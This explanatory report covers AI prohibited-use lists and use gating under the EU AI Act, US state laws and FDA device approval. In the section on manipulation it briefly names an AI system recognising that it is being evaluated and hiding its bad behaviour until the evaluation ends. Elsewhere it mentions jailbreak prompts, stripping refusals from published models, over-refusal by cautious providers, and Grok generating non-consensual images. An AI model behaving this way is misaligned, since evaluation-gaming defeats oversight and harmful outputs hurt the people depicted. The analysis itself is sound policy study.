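# Prohibited-use lists and use-case gating for general-purpose AI systems

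## What it means to ban or gate a use

A prohibited-use list is a written list of purposes for which nobody may use a given system. Such lists appear in laws, contracts and software licences. A use-case gate is a check that a person or company must pass before using a system for a particular purpose, such as an approval, a test or proof of identity. Neither tool is new. Medical device and aviation regulators have long tied permission to a stated use. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (April 2024) points out that public computers, websites and social media platforms had acceptable-use rules long before AI companies did.

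The best-known legal example in AI is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, which bans a short list of practices and attaches conditions to a longer list. AI developers also write their own rules, usually called a usage policy or acceptable use policy, which customers accept as part of the terms of service or the licence. But the most widely used AI systems have no single purpose. An assistant that can watch a video, write code and draft a letter will serve purposes that nobody wrote down in advance, so it is unclear how far a list of purposes can govern it.

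### System, capability, output and use

A system is a model and the software around it, as supplied by a company. A capability is something the system can do, such as telling an angry voice from a calm one, whether or not anyone asks it to. An output is what the system produces on one occasion. A use is what a person does with the system, for some purpose and in some setting.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a call centre with software that detects anger in a voice. If the centre uses the software to track its employees' emotions, it breaks the AI Act. The same ban does not apply if it uses the software on customers to help staff cope with angry callers. It may also use the software on employees for their personal training, so long as the results never reach HR and cannot affect anyone's assessment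 or promotion. The software is identical in each case, and the output ("this voice is angry") may be too. The ban depends on the setting, because an employer has power over its staff, and on the purpose, which is the only difference between training and tracking.

Company policies show the same split. Klyman, who compared the policies of thirty developers, separated bans on types of content from bans on types of end use. A reviewer can often check a content ban, such as one on malware or hate speech, by looking at the output. An end-use rule is harder to check. AI21 Labs, for example, did not allow customers to post its models' text automatically to any public site where more than 100 people might see it. The text itself could be harmless, so a reviewer would have to know where it was posted and whether a human approved it first.

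A use happens only once somebody has the system, so regulators who want to act earlier need something else to judge. In EU law this is the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the Act's definition: the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. The provider is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses it professionally. Anything outside the intended purpose that one could still expect, from ordinary human behaviour or from contact with other systems, counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse. (Neither set of Commission guidelines is binding, and the 2026 text is a draft for consultation. Only the EU's Court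 of Justice can settle what the Act means.)

### Bans, conditions and approvals

An outright ban is the simplest rule, since no safeguard makes the use lawful. An employer that adds human review or better data to a banned system still cannot lawfully use it.

Conditional permission allows a use once somebody has met set requirements. The AI Act treats the uses it calls high-risk this way, and the European Commission states in its draft that high-risk does not mean prohibited. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* page, the provider must, among other things, run a risk management system, meet quality criteria for its data, draw up technical documentation and build in logging.

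Prior approval is stricter because an outside authority must approve the use first. Police in the EU generally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority to use live facial recognition in a public place, and they can seek it only for a few listed purposes, such as finding particular victims or preventing a terrorist attack.

Rules also differ in how they treat a use that nobody listed. Default permit allows anything the list does not ban, while default deny allows only what somebody has approved. The AI Act is mainly a default-permit law. Its list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, changing it takes a formal legal act, and systems that pose little or no risk carry no obligations under the Act's risk tiers. Its rule on live facial recognition is a narrow exception that applies default deny. Developers' policies mostly permit by default too, although Klyman found that they generally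 add catch-all clauses, such as bans on illegal content, that cover more than the named items. Medical device regulation is closer to default deny, because a maker may market a device only for its authorised purposes.

The default determines who bears the consequences when drafters fail to foresee a use. With default permit, a harmful use they missed stays lawful until someone amends the list or another law covers it. The AI Act provides for a yearly review of its high-risk uses for this reason. With default deny, harmless new uses have to wait for approval. That may be tolerable for a product with a dozen plausible uses, but it would delay a great deal of ordinary work with a system that people put to new uses every day.

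A use that one law permits may still be illegal under another. For example, data protection and employment law still apply to uses that the AI Act does not restrict.

### Three requests about a job interview

Suppose a recruiter gives an AI assistant video recordings of her company's job interviews. She asks it to transcribe each interview, then to rank the candidates based on the transcripts, and finally to say which candidates looked enthusiastic and which looked nervous, judging by their faces. The last request is plausible. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, discusses an interview tool that evaluates facial expressions and tone of voice for signs of enthusiasm, confidence, stress or disengagement.

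The AI Act generally does not treat transcribing a job interview as a high-risk use. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, but the Act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for an assessment. The Commission's closest examples are tools that convert file formats, turn scanned documents into text or schedule interviews, and a plain transcript belongs with these. If the assistant also marks some answers as more useful than others, it is making a value judgement about material for the hiring decision, and the exemption probably no longer applies.

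The recruiter's ranking of applicants is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists a very similar system, which scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks them to decide who gets an interview. The use is high-risk even though the recruiter makes the final decision, because the Commission considers only whether the output appreciably influences the choice. The exemption for procedural tasks doesn't apply, because ranking people by suitability involves profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, and the Act never exempts a system that profiles people. The recruiter may still use the ranking if the requirements for high-risk systems are met. Legislators postponed those requirements, which will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated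 in October 2026.

Under the Commission's draft, components whose joint output materially influences a decision about a person count as one system, and a component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption. A transcription tool built to supply transcripts to a ranking tool is therefore part of a high-risk system, even if its transcripts are identical to those of an exempt standalone tool.

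The question about faces falls under a ban that has applied since 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, and the Commission applies it to job candidates too. The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission reads narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic use of certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers the protection of life and health. General monitoring of stress or wellbeing qualifies for neither, and a recruiter who wants to know which candidate seemed keen clearly doesn't either.

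Some ordinary requests come close to what this ban covers. Concluding that a candidate was happy is emotion recognition, but noting that she smiled is not. Inferring tiredness falls outside the ban because tiredness is a physical state. The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes the face, voice, posture and typing rhythm but not the content of written text. So the ban does not apply if the recruiter asks whether a candidate seems discouraged in the transcript, though an answer that helps decide who gets the job would still be an evaluation and hence high-risk. The limit to biometric data is the Commission's interpretation. The article itself refers to "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" and does not mention biometric data.

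### Where a gate can stand

To stop a banned use, somebody first has to recognise it, and what they can recognise depends on the point at which they look.

The earliest point at which a use can be banned or gated is when the system enters the market. At that stage, a regulator, or a provider checking its own product, can examine the system, its documentation and its declared purpose, but has no actual users to observe. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply largely at this stage because the provider must assess the intended use before releasing the system in the EU.

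The supplier can next restrict uses in the customer contract, when it can see who the customer is and what the customer says it will do. The Commission expects providers to rule out prohibited practices in their terms of use. Contracts can also loosen rules. Klyman warned that if developers agree private terms with, say, a weapons manufacturer, the public and regulators would be misled about who uses the model and for what, because they see only the published policy.

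At the account level, the developer can see a pattern in a user's requests over time and, if it checks identity, who is making them. It can cap the number of queries, close the account, or grant trusted access, which lets verified users do things it blocks for everyone else.

When a developer's software judges a single request, it often has little more than the prompt, any attached files and the draft answer. Developers train models to refuse some requests. They also run classifiers, which are models that sort requests or outputs into categories such as allowed and prohibited.

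Sanctions come last. By then an authority can find out what was done, to whom and in what setting, provided somebody complains or investigates. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in early 2026, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, that no authority had yet announced any action under the bans.

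The recruiter's question about faces shows how much the information about a use varies from stage to stage. At market entry, her assistant is a general helper with no particular connection to hiring. The contract may name her employer and exclude emotion recognition at work, though the ban binds the employer even if the contract doesn't include it. Her account might belong to an HR department, which hints at the use. The request itself could be a video clip and the words "how does she seem to you?", which a film student might also send. An investigator who later interviewed the people involved could establish that the woman in the clip was applying for a job, but only after the recruiter had her answer.

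Developers cannot always enforce their rules at every point. The Commission accepts that a provider may monitor for misuse, but not conduct general surveillance of its customers' activities. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model), people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see accounts or requests. Klyman considered enforceability a major limitation of use policies, especially for developers who publish their models' weights.

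### Why a general-purpose system is different

Much of this is easy for a product built for one task. The interview-scheduling software in the Commission's examples compares calendars, proposes times and sends reminders. Its maker can describe every intended use in a paragraph, and a regulator can check the product against that description. A customer could not use the software to rank candidates because it has no such function.

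A general-purpose AI system, as the Act defines it, can serve a variety of purposes, both directly and as part of other systems. The bans apply to it as they do to any other system, but its maker can't remove a capability to prevent a banned use without also removing permitted uses. The Commission accepts, for example, that emotion recognition to assist employees with autism can fall within the medical exception. The function that helps such an employee understand a colleague's expression is the same one the recruiter used on her candidates.

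The Commission also concedes that the provider of a general-purpose system may be unable to know the context in which it is used, or whether an exception applies. In such cases it expects only that the provider exclude the prohibited use in its terms, give deployers proper instructions, and act on misuse once aware of it. The provider is even further removed from the use when another company builds the assistant into its own recruitment software, because the provider then deals with that company and never with the recruiter.

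Declared purpose matters a great deal at market entry, but it is also weak evidence of what a general-purpose system is being used for. "Helps with whatever you ask" covers the transcript, the ranking and the faces equally. Under the Commission's draft response, a system marketed for everything counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. That may settle which legal duties apply, but the developer still can't tell from it which of the three requests a user is making. The scheduling software's design, by contrast, determined its use before anyone bought it.

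## How legislatures word a ban on a use

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists banned practices. The list had eight entries when it began to apply in February 2025. In each entry, legislators named a practice and then narrowed it by the setting, the data, the purpose or the harm, and none bans a technology outright. The table condenses the overview in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines.

| Banned practice | What narrows the ban |
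|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation and deception | The system must distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | The same test of distortion and harm |
| Social scoring | The score must lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
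| Building facial recognition databases by scraping images | Only untargeted scraping, from the internet or CCTV |
| Inferring emotions | Only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Categorising people by their biometric data | Only to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation |
| Identifying people live and at a distance by their biometric data | Only for law enforcement in public places, with listed exceptions |

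Seven of these bans apply to selling a system as well as to using it. The ban on live identification applies only to use, so a company may sell the police a system that they need permission to run. Because violations carry the Act's highest fines, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, though the Commission itself reads both "emotions" and "workplace" broadly.

### Harmful manipulation

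To apply the manipulation ban, an authority has to show that a system uses a certain kind of technique, that the technique distorts a person's behaviour, and that significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to follow. It also needs a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm.

The technique may be subliminal, such as images flashed too briefly to notice. It may be "purposefully manipulative", for example when a system uses personal data to tailor messages to someone's weak points. Or it may be deceptive; the Commission's example is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. No human has to intend any of this, despite the word "purposefully". A system may pick up manipulation from its training data, or because human raters scored manipulative answers highly. The Commission also counts it as deception if a system learns to recognise when it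 is being evaluated and suppresses its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. A chatbot that only gets facts wrong generally falls outside the ban, provided that the company has warned users and built in safeguards, and that the chatbot is not intended or used for sensitive matters such as health or elections.

The distortion must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The Commission borrows a test from EU consumer law and asks how an average member of the targeted group would respond. If the manipulation was tailored to one person, authorities may consider that person's response instead. The Act covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so it can apply even when no one intended the distortion.

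The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible. Bruises and temporary discomfort are not normally significant, though the same injury might be if the victims are children. The harm from a chatbot that encourages its users to kill themselves is clearly significant.

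The Commission applies these parts together to a wellbeing chatbot that is meant to help people live healthily but urges some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The system is illegal if one can reasonably expect certain users to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and the provider has not taken suitable precautions. This holds even if nobody at the company intended the harm and nobody has been hurt yet.

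The ban's wording does not mention precautions. The Commission considers them when it assesses whether the harm was reasonably likely, and it would not hold a provider responsible for causes outside the provider's control, such as events in a user's private life. The ban therefore probably matters most for a provider that could see a pattern of harm and did little about it. A violation also looks hard to prove, because an authority needs evidence about what people decided and why, and the transcript of one conversation would seldom supply that.

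### Emotion recognition at work

The ban on inferring emotions at work or in education applies even when no one is harmed, so an employer breaks it just by using the system. Legislators cited the employer's power over its staff and serious doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person is not consistent.

Without a harm test, the ban's scope depends heavily on how the setting is defined. The Commission says that a workplace can be a car, a shop floor or a video call, and that the ban protects trainees, volunteers and the self-employed as well as employees. An educational institution normally needs official accreditation, but it may be private or online. A person may therefore use an emotion-recognition app to study a language at home, but a school may not require its students to use the same app. A supermarket may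 use emotion recognition to spot customers who seem about to commit a robbery, if it does not track employees and has sufficient safeguards.

Systems aimed at other people sometimes record employees too. For example, cameras that look for aggression in a football crowd also film the security guards. The Commission does not apply the ban to such systems because they do not target employees, but it expects the operator to avoid screening staff where possible and to make sure that staff face no adverse consequences if they are screened.

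The Commission reads the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, because the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system has that limit. Collecting biometric data does not by itself break the ban. A university may track students' eye movements during an online exam to catch cheating, because where someone is looking is not an emotion. If the software also reports that a student is anxious, the university is breaking the law. Calling the emotion an attitude does not avoid the ban, since the Commission treats a finding that someone has an "angry attitude" as emotion recognition.

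The narrow medical and safety exceptions leave out some well-meant uses. An employer may not use emotion recognition to detect burnout or depression among staff. It also may not measure boredom, unless a lapse of concentration would be dangerous, for example around hazardous machines or chemicals. Even then, it may not use the readings to assess anyone's performance. The employer must also show an objective need, not just convenience, and consider less intrusive alternatives. Member states can also forbid medical uses at work.

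### What a general-purpose provider owes

Both bans apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission expects different things of a provider under each. Under paragraph 40 of its guidelines, the more demanding part, a provider should not market any system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way, and should take "effective and verifiable measures" against foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate. Deployers should not bypass the safeguards.

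For a chatbot that might manipulate people, the Commission has in mind safer design, technical safeguards, user controls and restrictions on use, all in place before release. A provider can at least test for manipulation, because it is visible in the conversation.

The lighter duties described earlier for a provider that cannot see the context, mainly terms of use and instructions, come from paragraph 41. It applies where a ban depends on a very specific purpose. The Commission puts five of the eight bans in this group, including the one on emotion recognition.

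The guidelines are not binding, so a provider that ignored paragraph 40 would break the law only if a court found the same duty in Article 5. Legislators have since written such a duty into the Act for two kinds of output.

### Grok and the two bans added in 2026

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures, some of which showed children, as public replies.

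Regulators responded under laws other than the AI Act. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok in the EU. Ireland's data protection regulator began its own inquiry in February. These proceedings concern how a company handles illegal content, platform risks and personal data, not whether anyone may market an image generator that undresses strangers on request. None of the AI Act's eight bans clearly covered such a generator.

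In November 2025 the European Commission had already proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. The proposal contained no new bans. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, traces the bans added later to March 2026, when the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one aimed at "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Parliament put forward an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content at the same time. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

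Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic pictures, recordings or similar material depicting the intimate parts of a real person who can be identified, or depicting such a person in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies if the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, as defined in an existing EU directive, and has no consent condition.

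Under a new paragraph, 1a, a provider breaks the law if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. The provider also breaks the law if the system's design, training or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". Those safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct any observed or reported misuse. A deployer breaks the law only if it "uses the system for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material".

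The European Union's legislators list possible safeguards in the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation. These include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and letting people report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. As the state of the art advances, safeguards that are adequate in 2026 may no longer be enough two years later.

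The ban on intimate images covers only realistic ones. Realism refers to the person's face, voice or body, so a credible nude of a real woman standing on the moon would count and a cartoon would not. The ban allows changing the background of an existing intimate picture, but not increasing what the picture exposes. The image must also show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the recitals expressly exclude partial nudity that shows neither. Many of the Grok pictures put women into bikinis or underwear. Even when made without the woman's consent, such a picture is probably outside Article 5 unless it exposes something on the legislators' list, such as the buttocks.

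### Banning a purpose and banning an output

If a company advertises an app that undresses anyone in a photo, an authority can prove the intended purpose from the sales page. A general-purpose assistant has no such page, and if the ban depended on purpose alone, its provider could answer that it sells a tool for editing pictures. The rule on foreseeable output prevents that defense. An inspector can send the assistant ordinary requests, repeat them to see what it produces, and then examine the safeguards. The provider's liability does not depend on what any particular user intended.

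The provider can run the same test before release, so the rule suits general-purpose systems better than a ban that depends on the workplace. But the test works only because most of the wrong lies in producing the output. There are few lawful reasons to make a realistic nude of an identifiable person without their consent. Emotion recognition is different because, as the call centre showed, the ban depends on where the system is used. A provider could test whether its assistant would call someone nervous, but the result would not show who was going to use it on job applicants.

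Even with intimate images, the output does not show whether the person depicted agreed. The legislators expect a system made for such images to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. The provider of a general-purpose assistant will probably find it cheaper to block realistic nudity altogether.

For users, whether the ban applies still depends on purpose. Someone who gets such a picture by accident has not broken the ban, and neither has a business that makes ordinary advertisements with an image generator whose provider neglected its safeguards. It is less clear whether the ban covers private individuals, because the AI Act's duties for deployers exclude purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission argued in 2025, before the new bans existed, that criminal activity can never be purely personal. On that reading, a teenager who privately uses an app to digitally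 undress a classmate could breach Article 5 as well as the criminal law.

### Objections to the new bans

EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, opposed the whole Omnibus and criticised these bans in particular. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), which EDRi published with Amnesty International, Access Now and six other groups, accepts that the harms are severe. EDRi's main worry is that the ban on intimate material is so broad that it could affect sex workers, consensual sexual expression between adults, sexual health information and content moderation. It also thinks the emphasis on identifiable people and body parts misses the real issue, which is consent.

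The European Union's legislators defend the bans as "closely tailored", noting that the ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. The recitals exclude non-realistic artistic nudes, virtual try-on tools, mammograms and the emergency treatment of patients who cannot consent. The legislators also argue that an explicit rule makes providers' duties clear. This seems a good answer on what is illegal, and it meets the point about consent, since the ban does not cover images to which an adult has validly consented.

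It is a weaker answer to EDRi's warning about over-filtering. A provider risks a very large fine for blocking too little but faces no penalty under the ban for blocking too much. A cautious company will therefore refuse some lawful requests, and the people EDRi mentions are the most likely to notice.

EDRi also argued that a company should not be liable just because somebody can jailbreak its general-purpose system, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The final wording largely reflects this, because a provider with reasonable and adequate safeguards is not liable for every failure. But those safeguards must account for foreseeable tricks that need no significant technical modification. The provider is therefore responsible if a prompt that circulates widely online still works months later, but probably not if someone retrains a published model to remove its refusals. For downloadable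 models, the legislators say only that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, which leaves authorities much to decide.

EDRi was also concerned about security testers. For child sexual abuse material, the regulation allows testing where national law recognises a defence for it. The recitals have no equivalent passage on intimate images of adults, although a tester could use pictures of people who have consented.

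EDRi's last complaint is that police and migration authorities may still use emotion recognition, and that European companies may still export systems they cannot sell at home.

### Illinois and Texas

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in 2025 and in force since August of that year, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing and, if the client consents in writing, to transcribe sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state's professional licensing department can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

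The Illinois law is easy to apply to therapists, because the department already licenses them and can ask what they delegated. It is also easy to apply to an app sold as an "AI therapist", but harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The law defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve someone's mental health, but it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. If a user tells a general-purpose chatbot that he cannot cope, and it responds supportively for the next hour, it is not obvious that its developer has offered him therapy.

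The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bases its bans on intent. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also prohibits developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone are not enough to prove that intent. The ban on child sexual abuse material and unlawful deepfakes applies only if the developer or deployer acted with the sole intent of producing or distributing them. The law also protects a developer when someone else puts its system to a prohibited use. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation that could have been fixed to $200,000 for one that could not.

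These laws would treat the Commission's wellbeing chatbot very differently. In the EU, it can be illegal because of its effects. In Texas, the rule on self-harm would not cover it, because nobody meant it to hurt anyone. In Illinois, the first question would be whether its advice amounts to therapy. The gap is wider for image generators, since hardly any general-purpose system exists solely to make illegal pictures. Texas's approach gives developers more certainty, but its AI act does little about harm that a company foresaw and tolerated.

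Federal law could displace both statutes, but only through an act of Congress or a court ruling, because a president cannot void a state statute by order. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones.

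### Changing the list and enforcing it

In the EU, only new legislation can add a ban to Article 5 or remove one. The European Commission can add high-risk uses itself, within limits, but it can only assess each year whether the bans need changing and propose changes. The first assessment, the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), sets two conditions for a new ban. An AI practice outside the current list must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU law must leave a gap.

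The Commission had asked member states at a meeting in May 2025 whether the list should change. Most of those present saw no need, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that they had too little experience with the bans. One member state suggested banning systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing law covered the risk well enough but flagged the idea for further monitoring.

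Ten months after that meeting, following the Grok scandal, the Council asked for a new ban. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May 2026, about two weeks before the Commission published its assessment. The Council gave final approval on 29 June (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). About nine months passed between the Council's first draft and the ban taking effect.

EDRi objects that this bypassed the yearly review, and that the Omnibus lacked a robust impact assessment and a proper public consultation. The objection is fair about the evidence but weaker on the law, because the review cannot change Article 5 by itself and Parliament and the Council would have had to legislate anyway. The episode suggests that a public scandal gets the list changed faster than a scheduled review does.

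Enforcement has started slowly. The Future of Privacy Forum had found no action under the bans by early 2026, and the Commission's assessment partly explains why. The rules for enforcing the bans took effect only on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans themselves, and in May some member states were still designating their authorities. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can now complain to these authorities. The Act's maximum fine for companies applies to both the old and new bans, while EU institutions can be fined at most €1.5 million.

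The Omnibus also changed who enforces the Act against the largest providers. With some exceptions, it gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems built into very large online platforms. Grok appears to fit both descriptions. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and accept binding commitments in place of a finding against the company. It can impose penalties on a company that defies it of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It must publish its decisions on violations and commitments and name the parties.

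National authorities still supervise other companies that only use such systems. If an employer used a large developer's assistant to read applicants' faces, a national authority would pursue the employer, and the AI Office would decide whether the developer had done enough to prevent that use. By early December 2026, these authorities had been able to enforce the original bans for four months and the new ones for a few days.

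## How medical devices are approved for a stated use

American medical device law comes close to default deny, unlike the AI Act's list of bans. Some types of device need no review before sale. For the rest, a company must state in writing what the device is for, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the device against that statement before permitting its sale.

### One device and its stated use

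Suppose a company has trained software to spot collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that hospital radiologists can read the suspicious images first. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) explains that the company must specify the device's intended use and its indications for use when it applies. The intended use is the device's general purpose, here helping radiologists decide which X-rays to read first. The indications for use are more specific and state the condition, the patients and the setting, here collapsed lung in adults at a hospital.

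Intended use determines whether software is a medical device. US law counts a product as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Sandalow and colleagues note that a tool that only transcribes a doctor's notes would probably fall outside that definition, but if it also suggests a diagnosis, the FDA could regulate that function. The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the example of software that analyses retinas, which is a device if it looks for disease but not if it is used to let people into a secure building.

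The purpose also strongly affects the risk class. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, class II covers moderate risk, and class III covers devices that sustain life or pose a significant risk. All three classes carry basic duties, such as registering the device and reporting injuries, but the review before sale is stricter for riskier devices. Most AI devices so far are in class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The X-ray software would probably be in class II too, since a radiologist still reads every image.

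### Three routes to market

Most devices of this kind take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company picks a similar product that is already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent". The FDA first compares the intended uses of the two products, and if they differ, the new device is not substantially equivalent. It then compares the technology, which can differ as long as the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness. A device that uses AI can therefore be equivalent to one that does not, as the FDA confirms in draft guidance.

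For the X-ray software, a good predicate would be an earlier product that flags urgent chest images. The company would need to show how often its software catches a collapsed lung, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. The company might not need to run a clinical trial, because 510(k) submissions often don't require one.

If nobody has sold a comparable device and the risk is low or moderate, the company can request De Novo classification. The FDA then creates a new device type and sets special controls for it, such as particular tests or warnings. Later companies can use the first product as their predicate. Class III devices go through premarket approval, the strictest route. The company must support its device with clinical evidence and cannot rely on a comparison with another company's device.

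Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, wrote that about 98% of the devices that need review before sale go through the 510(k) route, and defended it as right for most of them. But O'Reilly (2019), who helped write the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, recalls in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* that the drafters meant substantial equivalence as a temporary bridge between newer devices and older ones. They also wanted to avoid the cost and complexity of drug approval, which probably helps explain why the method is still in use. It saves work by relying on an earlier decision, so anything that decision missed carries over to the new device. Small differences between successive devices can also add up to a large difference from the first product, even if each step looked reasonable at the time.

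The FDA authorised its first AI device in 1995. Its list of authorised AI devices had 950 entries in August 2024, more than 1,250 in July 2025 and about 1,450 by June 2026. Radiology accounted for 77% of the July 2025 list and cardiology for another 9%. The list records permission to sell, so it does not show how many hospitals use the devices or how well the devices work there. As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, the technology behind language models. The FDA had warned in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that the limits of such a device's intended use can be hard to confirm.

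### Adding a second disease

Suppose the company discovers that its software can also find lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes early cancers. Its customers already run the software on the right images, but the company can't advertise the new function because its authorisation covers only collapsed lungs.

The company would normally file another 510(k), and the FDA would consider whether nodules fit within the same intended use. A specific indication sometimes falls within a more general one, and the FDA's *Guidance for Industry on General/Specific Intended Use* sets out principles for deciding when it does. Moving an image with a nodule up the queue might count as the same general purpose. Reporting that the nodule looks malignant probably would not, because the software would then be diagnosing cancer rather than just sorting images. For that, the company would need a different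 predicate that does the same job, or would have to go through De Novo classification or premarket approval.

*The Special 510(k) Program* (FDA, 2019) allows a shorter version of the review for certain changes in indications. It suits changes that a company can evaluate with well-established methods and report in a summary. The X-ray company may have trouble qualifying, because its evidence on collapsed lungs does little to show how well the software finds nodules.

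A company can make some changes to a device without a new submission by describing them in advance in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 because its reviews assume that a product will stay much the same after approval, but AI software often changes. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025.

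In a plan, the company describes each change it expects to make, explains how it will make and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. The X-ray company could plan to retrain its software each year on images from newer machines, release the update only if accuracy holds up on a fixed set of test images, and tell hospitals which version they are running. If it keeps to the plan, it can make those updates without going back to the FDA.

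The company could not use such a plan to add nodules, because that would extend the device to a new disease. According to Sandalow and colleagues, the FDA has indicated that every change under a plan must stay within the device's intended use and indications for use. The plan speeds up improvements to a use that the FDA has already reviewed.

The company could, however, ship the nodule function locked. The FDA has said that it may not always review a software function that a maker includes in the design but locks out. The maker must then obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. The function can therefore be installed on a hospital's computers for years while permission to use it is still pending. The company can lock the nodule finder because it is a separate function with its own output, and switching it off affects nothing else.

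### Proving what a product is for

Companies could easily evade a gate based on stated purposes if they only had to state a harmless one. During a 510(k) review, the FDA mostly accepts the company's description of a device's intended use, which it takes from the proposed labelling (the instructions and other material supplied with the device). It turns to other evidence only in rare cases. Once the device is on sale, the agency can use a much wider range of evidence (FDA Law Blog, *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation*, 2017).

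The rule for that second stage, *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4, 2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent can include advertising, labels and spoken or written statements, as well as the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. If the company's conduct shows a different intent from the one it privately held, the private intent doesn't matter.

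When the FDA last revised the rule, some companies and trade groups argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. The agency refused, and in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, it listed cases in which such claims were worthless as evidence. A shop in Minnesota sold synthetic drugs as incense and bath salts, labeled as not for human consumption. A jury convicted the defendants, who knew that customers bought the products to get high. Another seller imported the active ingredient of some cough suppressants and sold it for recreational use. Five of his customers died within four months. The ingredient was not a controlled substance, so prosecutors had to rely on its intended use. He received a 77-month sentence.

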